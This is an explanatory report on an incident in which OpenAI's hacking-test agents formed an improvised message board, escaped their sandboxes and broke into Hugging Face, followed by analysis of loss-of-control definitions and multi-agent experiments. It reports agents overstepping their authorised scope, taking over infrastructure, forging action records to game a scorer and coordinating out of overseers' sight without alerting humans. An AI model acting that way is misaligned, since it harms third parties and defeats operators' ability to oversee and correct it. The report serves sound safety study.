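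The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to capture a flag, as in Anthropic's exercises. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and it ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could reach only a few things outside their sandboxes. One was Artifactory, a store of software packages that many of them used to install what they needed without going online.

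### The first notes

The notes began in May, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file for a task but couldn't reach it. According to OpenAI, the agent reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it saved a note in Artifactory that asked for the file by name and ended "upload if found!" The next day other agents came across notes like this one and started writing their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them save files in Artifactory, so they didn't need to break in.

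Agents soon used the notes for more than requesting files. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly with information from the notes. On 26 June an agent gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and other agents then ran their own programs on it.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and going online without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run and the improvised message board, but those on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory offline, and investigators then found that someone had taken it over.

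OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the notes, and blocked the routes the agents had used, but it did not change the models. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know at the time how significant the messages between agents were.

### One agent asks for help

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. Most of those that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that the company never intended to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

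The agents discovered one another by accident. A stuck agent would look for another way to get its flag, and Artifactory was one of the few places it could look. There it could see which packages other agents were fetching and work out that others were there. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, some agents were exchanging messages.

About six hours later, an agent that knew nothing of those messages started the message board that most of the others later used. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the rest of the program ignored whatever the flaw produced. It could create folders in Artifactory, so it created one and used the folder's name to plead for ideas. Any agent that opened the same part of Artifactory could read the name and reply by creating another folder.

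Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them responded to the discovery by writing "OH MY GOD!" in its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched.

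The agents that joined the board were mostly stuck on their tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. On those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part.

It isn't certain how many of the 198 tasks were truly impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of all its tasks cannot be solved by exploiting the intended flaw. That is more than the share of tasks that no model has solved, perhaps because agents sometimes reach a flag by another route.

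### Names, assignments and vetoes

At first the board was full of questions. Agents took names, usually based on their tasks, so others could reply to them, and some with identical tasks formed teams. A folder name is too short to hold a file, so the agents cut files into pieces and posted each piece separately. They shared more than 5,000 files this way in under a week.

Some conventions took more than one attempt to catch on. On the evening of 9 July an agent set up a mailbox for its own messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, the main list had become too long to read comfortably, so another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt, and this time others copied it.

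The most important coordinator arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger reasoning budget, so the founder handed over its notes. The coordinator decided that it should "not own everything" and sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

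The coordinator didn't command the group, though. Even while it was active, it sent only about a tenth of all assignments, and many agents had been working on the same projects before it arrived.

The agents developed rules to avoid getting in one another's way. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and important shared files had an owner. In one case a file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. Another agent checked what the team had done in an earlier emergency and announced a countdown. After receiving no veto, it put its own copy in place, and the owner later thanked it.

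The rules didn't always work well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when none replied. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name. After that, at least 19 agents published digital keys that others could use to verify their messages, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

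Some of the group's experiments could cause the agent that ran them to fail. In one, agents tried to learn how the automated scorer handles an answer, which an agent never sees because it stops running once it submits. One agent suggested that those about to finish leave a program running that would report back to the board. The report would come too late to help the agent that sent it, and that agent could fail if the program malfunctioned. Several tried it anyway, and one report eventually revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

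The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little of their budget left. One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent, telling it that it had nothing to lose and that its result "saves hundreds". Another agent received permission for an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath". In an early test, one agent tried to force its own machine to restart and was never heard from again. Others warned the board not to repeat the attempt.

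Wijk and colleagues found many agents whose reasoning mentioned helping their "peers", and they noticed none that tried to free-ride on the others' work. But the agents also considered their own chances. The one that had proposed reporting on the scorer removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too great. Many volunteers thought they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose by volunteering. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero".

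### A scorer that did not exist

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. Their main problem was getting the flags accepted. They had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if its record showed that it had already seen its flag.

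They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test did not examine the records. Any agent could have passed by submitting the flag, but the agents spent days of organised research, and much of the attack on Hugging Face, trying to fool a check that did not exist.

This was a correlated failure. The agents ran on one or two models, read the same paper and then read one another's messages, and the mistake persisted among hundreds of them. Sharing information gave each agent more discoveries to build on, but not an independent opinion.

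The coordinator pursued three ways to fool the scorer: swapping the target software for an easier version, altering the records, and tampering with the scoring itself. Some agents made their records show commands or results that differed from the real ones, but by 13 July no agent had found a general way to pass.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since some of it may have been a distraction. For example, the agents put a lot of effort into predicting when their machines would restart, and several of their confident predictions were wrong.

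### The attack of 11 to 13 July

The attack grew out of this research. On 9 July the board's founder discovered a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next morning an agent called 38148c found working logins that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent obtained private files from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 began running its own commands on the company's machines. Throughout the attack, the agents combined exposed logins with software flaws at both companies.

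Other agents switched to the attack within hours. About 20% of those on the board were already doing work related to Hugging Face when 38148c got its files, and the share soon rose above 90%. Wijk and colleagues base the 90% figure on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Including agents that arrived later, about 700 took part. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's content was about Hugging Face.

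Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, including preparations on other companies' systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these actions took place on 11 July alone.

JAN183411 and a few others divided the attackers into "lanes", each with its own part of the job. Then, at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect something outside the agents' control ended the runs. By early that morning, all 11 agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone.

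The attack slowed but did not end. Hugging Face counted 3,892 actions on 12 July, about half the previous day's total, and just after midnight the remaining agents copied some of the company's source code. They kept going until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, about a day and a half after the coordinators had stopped. Removing the coordinators did not stop the group, because the logins and instructions they had posted were still on the board.

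### Why so many agents joined

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining logins or infrastructure that the group could share | 66 |
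| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The published accounts disagree about the agents' main reason for the attack. Hugging Face believed that they had come to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records. They told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents already knew how to generate the flags.

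The evidence favours Wijk and colleagues' explanation, because they could read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents did. But Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the AI's classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a record of someone else's successful attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

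A few agents set limits for themselves. One refused to take part, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen access. When an agent asked on the board whether it could email a researcher to request a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. Agents could restrain each other through the board, but far more often their posts there made the attack seem acceptable.

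No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some of these reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others thought they had no way to contact anyone. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traced much of this behaviour to how it had trained the research model. It trains its leading models to split up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents in training had learned to cooperate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and the training then reinforced the habit.

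In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The model had also been in training while the earlier notes were in Artifactory, so deleting them on 6 July could not remove what it had learned by then.

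Training had rewarded other kinds of rule-breaking too. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time. The website offered no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine and changed its clock.

The research model had also learned to be unusually persistent, much like the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released. Persistence helps with hard tasks, but it also gives an agent more time to try other things when the task is impossible.

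OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. Its own account casts some doubt on this, because the first notes came from agents doing ordinary training tasks, and the company admits that it is difficult to remove every unsolvable task from training on such a scale. However, its preliminary tests suggest that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make ExploitGym agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. Its customers may therefore face much less risk than its researchers did.

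The training records show that these habits grew, but they don't show how much each one contributed to the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training, so this part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

### What the agents controlled and what they left unharmed

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained administrator-level access to a connected group of computers. They obtained logins for the company's private network and messaging system and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but nobody accepted it.

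The damage was much smaller than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and the company verified that the software it distributes was clean. According to the company's later timeline, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected to hacking tests, and the only customer records they read were technical data about searches.

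The agents also used other people's systems. Their main base outside OpenAI was a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and they stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI has not named. The agents do not appear to have breached either company's own systems.

At OpenAI, agents regained administrator rights over Artifactory on 13 July. On 19 July they took over the computers that ran it and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model and made themselves administrators using a key and working code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. The group's access could therefore outlast the agents that first obtained it.

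OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products. Agents also planted a doctored copy of some test software where other runs might have picked it up, but OpenAI found no sign that any did.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, using a language model to sort through its security alerts. It then tried to analyse the attackers' records with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code. Hugging Face completed the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. On 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack, it still didn't know which model was responsible.

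OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert warned OpenAI of strange activity in its own research systems, and about five and a half hours later it began to shut down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face logins among the files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the logins while responding to the attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

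Forlini notes that OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. Even then, the alert was about the agents' later attack on OpenAI, not the one on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken longer to connect them to the Hugging Face breach, although Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory store.

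OpenAI says its new monitoring, which reads agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But the alert of 27 June had already led staff to the message board, and they let the run continue. Better detection would have helped only if staff had then stopped the agents.

### Limits of the investigations

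Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to investigate. The company limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The description of the May notes and the 19 July takeover therefore comes from OpenAI's account, which the investigators neither saw in advance nor checked.

OpenAI first gave the investigators a set of transcripts that turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. It later supplied many more, and the final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI could also remove anything that was not already public, and it limited them to 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in their report.

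The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their main conclusions.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes and often adopted the agents' point of view. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

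The two reports of 26 August appear to conflict about the agents' tampering with records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, or about 7%. All of these entries were small, obvious tests, though a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

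Forlini also points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, but Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to the intended flaw. It is therefore hard to blame the attack on vague instructions, whereas one partly could in Anthropic's tests.

### Who was in charge

OpenAI set the original goal of retrieving a flag by using a particular flaw. The agents adopted the goals of deceiving a scorer and breaking into Hugging Face on their own, as ways to pass their tests. Some even gave up their own chance of passing to improve the chances of others.

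The agents chose all the steps, and the only approvals came from other agents. In GTG-1002's campaign, the operators had approved the most important decisions.

The agents also arranged the cooperation. No human designed the board, appointed the coordinator or wrote the rules about vetoes. OpenAI had taught its models to work together and had left them a shared place to write, but it meant to keep these agents isolated.

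OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time by ending their runs, and there is no sign that the agents could have prevented it. OpenAI did so 11 days after the first messages of 8 July and 68 days after the note about the protein file. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, which it did about two and a half days after they first obtained its private files. Definitions of loss of control differ on whether they include an attack that the operator could have ended but didn't know about.

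## Whether the Hugging Face attack was loss of control

The attack was loss of control under looser definitions but not under the strictest ones. The strictest definitions exclude it because OpenAI could stop it by ending the agents' runs, which was not ruinously expensive. Much of the argument about the attack has instead been about its cause, the agents' goals and how well OpenAI behaved.

### Three readings of the attack

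OpenAI does not quite call the attack loss of control. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attack as a "warning shot" in which agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", and concludes that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The case for using the term is that nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and nobody there connected the company's agents to the attack until a week after it had ended.

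Others see the attack as a security failure at an ordinary company. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick adds that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". Klonick wrote this in July, and reports published in August supported much of it. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login, set them tasks that may have been impossible and let a run continue after a security alert. It also used monitors to read the chains of thought of many of its other models, but did not run them on these tests. Saying that someone left the door open is still an exaggeration, because the agents found several previously unknown flaws in the package store.

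On the third reading, the attack was reward hacking on a very large scale, by agents whose only goal was to pass a test. The behaviour of the message board's main coordinator fits this reading well. According to Wijk and colleagues, it hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also be running the programs that the agents had to break into. The agents it sent to check found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack. However, its record ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

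OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering logins and access for the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Agents can behave this way without having a larger ambition because access helps with almost any goal, as Omohundro argued. A modest aim therefore puts little limit on what agents will do to achieve it.

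All three readings can be true. Poor security explains how the agents got out, reward hacking explains why they tried, and loss of control describes the situation this left everyone else in. A lorry that rolls down a hill because its driver forgot the handbrake is still out of control. The readings conflict only when someone says that the attack was "just" a security failure or "just" reward hacking.

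### Applying the Safety Report's definition

The agents were general-purpose AI systems, as the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires. Whether they were also outside anyone's control depends on whether being able to stop them counts as control even if nobody does so. OpenAI could have ended the runs on any day from 8 July onwards, but it didn't know it needed to. Chin and colleagues say control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and here the sensing had failed. It is therefore reasonable to say nobody controlled the agents until 19 July.

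The attack does not meet the last part of the definition, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI began ending the runs on the evening of 19 July. OpenAI reports that early the next day its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Staff then rebuilt the affected computers, and on 29 July they shut down the last remaining version of the research model's family. The agents had resisted little at Hugging Face. When the company cut off their access, one agent assumed that the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover, and another told the board that its login no longer worked.

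OpenAI spent far more on the aftermath. It paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company mentions "significant cost and delays" but gives no figure. Most of this spending was meant to prevent another incident, so it shouldn't count towards the cost of ending this one. Gruetzemacher reads the definition as covering only catastrophic or existential risks, and the attack falls far short of that.

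### Whether it could have lasted

OpenAI's first attempt to regain control failed. The company brought a rebuilt package store online early on 6 July, and less than two days later agents were using it to reach the internet again.

The second attempt worked, but the agents did some of their most serious damage after the first alert. It came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read the 956 stored secrets, took full control of one of the machines the package store ran on and created a new administrator account for themselves. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the OpenAI security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but a group that wanted to stop its overseers from seeing its actions would have had a good opportunity.

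On the other hand, the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company's report describes no copy of the model running anywhere else. OpenAI could still switch the agents off, however much access they had gained. A group of agents that had copied itself to machines in several countries would be much harder to shut down.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, reports evidence that AI systems have particular abilities that could undermine control, but none that current systems can cause full loss of control. The agents in the Hugging Face attack showed several of these abilities, including hacking, deception and acquiring resources, but did not show that they could survive a determined attempt to stop them.

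### Applying Apollo's grades

Stix and colleagues grade severity and persistence, and persistence is the harder of the two to judge here. Once OpenAI knew about the agents, it could easily prevent further actions, because ending a run ends the agent. The harm already under way was harder to interrupt, because stolen logins kept working until someone replaced them, and agents running on a different model used a key that earlier agents had left behind. But interrupting it took days of work, which is not much compared with the disasters that Stix and colleagues had in mind.

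No published figure suggests that the attack did anywhere near $1.4 billion in damage, the threshold for bounded loss of control. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has asked OpenAI for $100 million to help Hugging Face's users build better defences. That isn't an estimate of the damage, but even if it were, it would be only about 7% of the threshold. The attack's severity therefore makes it a deviation, the lowest of the three grades.

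This is the correct result under Apollo's rules, but it isn't very informative. Stix and colleagues also give the example of an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A grade that covers both an unwanted purchase and a break-in at two companies is too broad. The attack also fits the description of a deviation badly, since deviations are supposed to be simple to stop at little or no cost. Stix and colleagues say that stopping a *bounded* loss of control might require shutting down or replacing critical servers, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

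They allow that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's scale is better suited to judging this because it measures warning signs rather than damage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reserve Level 5 for cases in which corrective measures fail, and in this attack the measures eventually worked. But the attack has most of the features of Level 4: at least three warning signs in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. Level 4 also requires such incidents to be widespread, and it is uncertain whether they are.

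| Definition | Was the attack loss of control? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | No | OpenAI regained control at a cost it could bear |
| Stix and colleagues | No, it was a deviation | The damage was apparently far below $1.4 billion |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No, but it was a serious warning sign | Several signs occurred together, but OpenAI could still correct the problem |
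| Uuk and colleagues | Yes, for a time | OpenAI neither predicted nor steered what the agents did |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for both companies | OpenAI couldn't keep its agents in, and Hugging Face couldn't keep them out |

The attack is probably best described as a contained loss of control. OpenAI lost control of its agents for at least 11 days and then regained it. Without the word "contained", the description would suggest a catastrophe. Calling the attack only a security breach would omit that no person was directing the intruders.

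### How much of an outlier it was

OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier, and its scale was unusual, but the kinds of behaviour involved were not. Several researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. From 26 May they posed as one of its administrators, partly by registering a name that looked identical but contained a Cyrillic letter. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, so their findings neither support nor contradict OpenAI's claim.

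OpenAI's best evidence that its customers face less risk comes from an experiment it ran after the attack. It tested how often a model working on ExploitGym breaks into off-limits infrastructure, and compared the sparse set-up it uses for research models with the one in its products. The product set-up has a different harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and a fuller system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before its task), which encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With the product set-up, the tendency to break in could fall to less than a hundredth of its level with the research set-up.

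This suggests that an agent's surroundings and instructions strongly affect whether it behaves this way. That is good news for customers, who are also protected by filters that block dangerous hacking requests and by a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI ran that reviewer on records of the attack, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

But the result is preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested or give the rate before the fall. It attributes the improvement to the set-up in ChatGPT in one passage of its technical report, and to the set-up in Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also says only that the tendency *can* fall this far, not how often it does.

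A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If a hundredth as many had joined the attack, there would have been seven instead of 700. Seven agents would have had far fewer discoveries to share, so they might have achieved much less than a hundredth of what the 700 did. Yet a single agent found the Hugging Face logins and was the first to extract private files. The experiment measured how individual agents behave, so it provides little evidence about how a group of them would.

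The finding is also of little use for tests like the one that led to the attack. Companies often run these tests without the safeguards in their products, so the relevant rate is the one under the sparse set-up.

People worried about misaligned AI can overclaim as well. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a round-up of reactions, quotes a warning from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. If so, the attack could not show that such training fails. Wijk and colleagues later weakened this suspicion but did not settle it. They understood that the research model was not built simply to comply with every request, but OpenAI removed some details of its training from their report. A few of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model, though without its usual safeguards.

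### "Rogue", "swarm" and "tribe"

In the Techdirt article, Glyn Moody objects to saying that the agents went "rogue", calling the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for headlines but likely to obscure important issues. The word does suggest that the agents turned against OpenAI, whereas they were still trying to pass the test it had set them. Moody still takes the danger seriously, and describes the agents' impersonation of people as worrying.

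Klonick makes a different complaint, that frightening language can serve the company it appears to criticise. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps to advertise an industry's grandest claims by accepting them. In Klonick's view, OpenAI's first announcement described a failure of its own controls as proof of how capable its models were. Klonick fears that this will lead lawmakers to prepare for unstoppable machines instead of making companies secure their tests.

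Klonick explicitly denies that OpenAI staged the attack for publicity, and a real disaster can still make good advertising, so replying that OpenAI would hardly invent an incident that forced it to pause training doesn't answer Klonick's argument. The company's August reports are a better answer, because they describe missed warnings and a shared login in some detail, and neither is flattering. Hugging Face had a commercial interest in the story too. *Highlights* points out that Delangue shared posts praising the "heroic stand" of GLM-5.2, a freely available model of the kind that Hugging Face's business depends on. But GLM-5.2 only helped to analyse the attack after the agents had broken in.

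Michael Morris, who studies how human groups form shared norms, thinks the agents are better described as a tribe than as a swarm (*I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, 2026). Each member of a swarm reacts to its neighbours, as ants do when they follow a scent, while a tribe has shared rules, members who make sacrifices for the group and institutions that outlast them. Morris sees all three of these features in the agents' vetoes, risky experiments and digital signatures, and considers a tribe a much more powerful form of collective intelligence.

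The agents' rules and sacrifices go beyond anything ants do, but some of Morris's evidence is weaker than it sounds. Morris compares the agents' tampering with their records to the way people manage their reputations, but the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. The agents introduced signatures after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. They may also have picked up habits such as vetoes from the human writing their models were trained on, so the group may not have evolved them as human tribes did.

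A few agents could also lead others in the group astray, a weakness that Morris associates with swarms. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its user had not asked for it. OpenAI reports that another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and that the first treated this as permission. Members of the supposed tribe ignored one another's requests to pause, and a few left because they thought the attack was wrong.

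The choice of word has practical consequences. Removing the leaders may stop a group that depends on them, but this attack outlasted its main coordinators, so a defender would also need to delete the shared notes and replace the stolen logins. Calling the group a tribe or a civilisation may help people notice that removing the leaders isn't enough, but it may also make the group sound like an independent power, when a company had built every member and was paying for the computers.

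### Responsibility without intent

None of this relieves OpenAI of responsibility, because people are often responsible for harm they didn't intend. Many legal systems would hold the driver who forgot the lorry's handbrake liable for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. Intent matters more in criminal law. Hacking offences usually require it, so it would be hard to convict anyone at OpenAI of breaking into Hugging Face.

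A negligence claim would depend largely on what OpenAI could have foreseen. The general kind of harm usually has to be foreseeable, but not the exact course of events, so it may not be enough for the company to say that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. By 5 July OpenAI's staff had seen agents go online without permission, exchange messages through the package store and take over the store, and the company restarted its hacking tests two days later.

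An even closer precedent began on 13 May, when, OpenAI reports, an agent in training used a Hugging Face login that someone had exposed online. On 26 May other agents used more of these logins to set up a relay on Hugging Face's own site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July attack. An internal team noticed some forbidden internet use around that time, but OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether the team knew about the logins. If it did, OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that an intrusion at Hugging Face was unforeseeable.

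It is uncertain how a court would apply these principles to AI agents, and Klonick lists "no clear liability" among the problems the attack exposed.

The moral case is simpler. OpenAI's staff decided to run the tests with fewer safeguards, let one continue after an alert and restart them after a break-in, and other people bore part of the risk. The agents can't pay compensation, so if the blame fell only on them, Hugging Face would have to bear the cost of a test it never agreed to join.

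Running the tests was not the mistake. Beth Barnes of METR, whose comments appear in *Highlights*, argues that OpenAI deserves credit for testing models that rarely refuse, because everyone benefits from knowing what such models can do. But more dangerous tests require more care.

Several parties can also share responsibility. ExploitGym included tasks that may be impossible, some Hugging Face users had left their logins in public, and Hugging Face's own software had flaws. But only OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning as they planned the attack or switch them off.

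## Experiments on what AI agents do in groups

The Hugging Face attack happened once, under unplanned conditions, so we can't tell from it which conditions mattered. Experiments can vary them one at a time. A month after the attack, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described tests in which groups of Claude agents shared projects, competed for customers or received conflicting orders. These tests and several other recent studies provide evidence about three premises of the argument about autonomy and coordination: that a group can do things its members can't, that safe members can form an unsafe group, and that copies of the same model fail together.

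### Finding software flaws together

Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had identical instructions and a shared forum, and each worked on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were both real and new. For comparison, the researchers gave other agents a section of code each and no way to communicate. The table shows the results for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes, so the number of tokens is a measure of how much work it did.

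| | Group with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | about 5 | 3.2 |

The group was three times as productive overall, but it could search anywhere, while the researchers had told the independent agents to stay in each project's core code. About half of the flaws the group found were outside that code. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core code. The two sets had only 12 flaws in common, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

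The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this to work better than uncoordinated searching in future, but the experiment doesn't show that it already does, because independent agents might also have found more if they had been free to choose where to look. The experiment modestly supports the premise that groups can do new things.

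### Building and deciding together

Groups did much worse when their members depended on one another's work. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and every game was bad. Giving the agents set roles, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference.

The models failed to coordinate in different ways. In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and those running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted with other changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and got their changes accepted.

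Another of Anthropic's tests examined how agents pool information. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. The second candidate is better by four points to three, but the agents will see this only if they share what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often choose the worse option in such cases.

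Anthropic ran 400 such decisions for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, but the facts that every agent knew pointed to the worse option. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so putting agents in a group can make them less capable as well as more capable.

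### Copies that make the same choice

Agents that run on the same model and receive similar instructions tend to do the same thing, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make anything impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

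Another experiment shows how agents could cause harm by independently doing the same thing. Agents had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each agent soon wrote a program that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. It might have coped if only one agent had run such a program.

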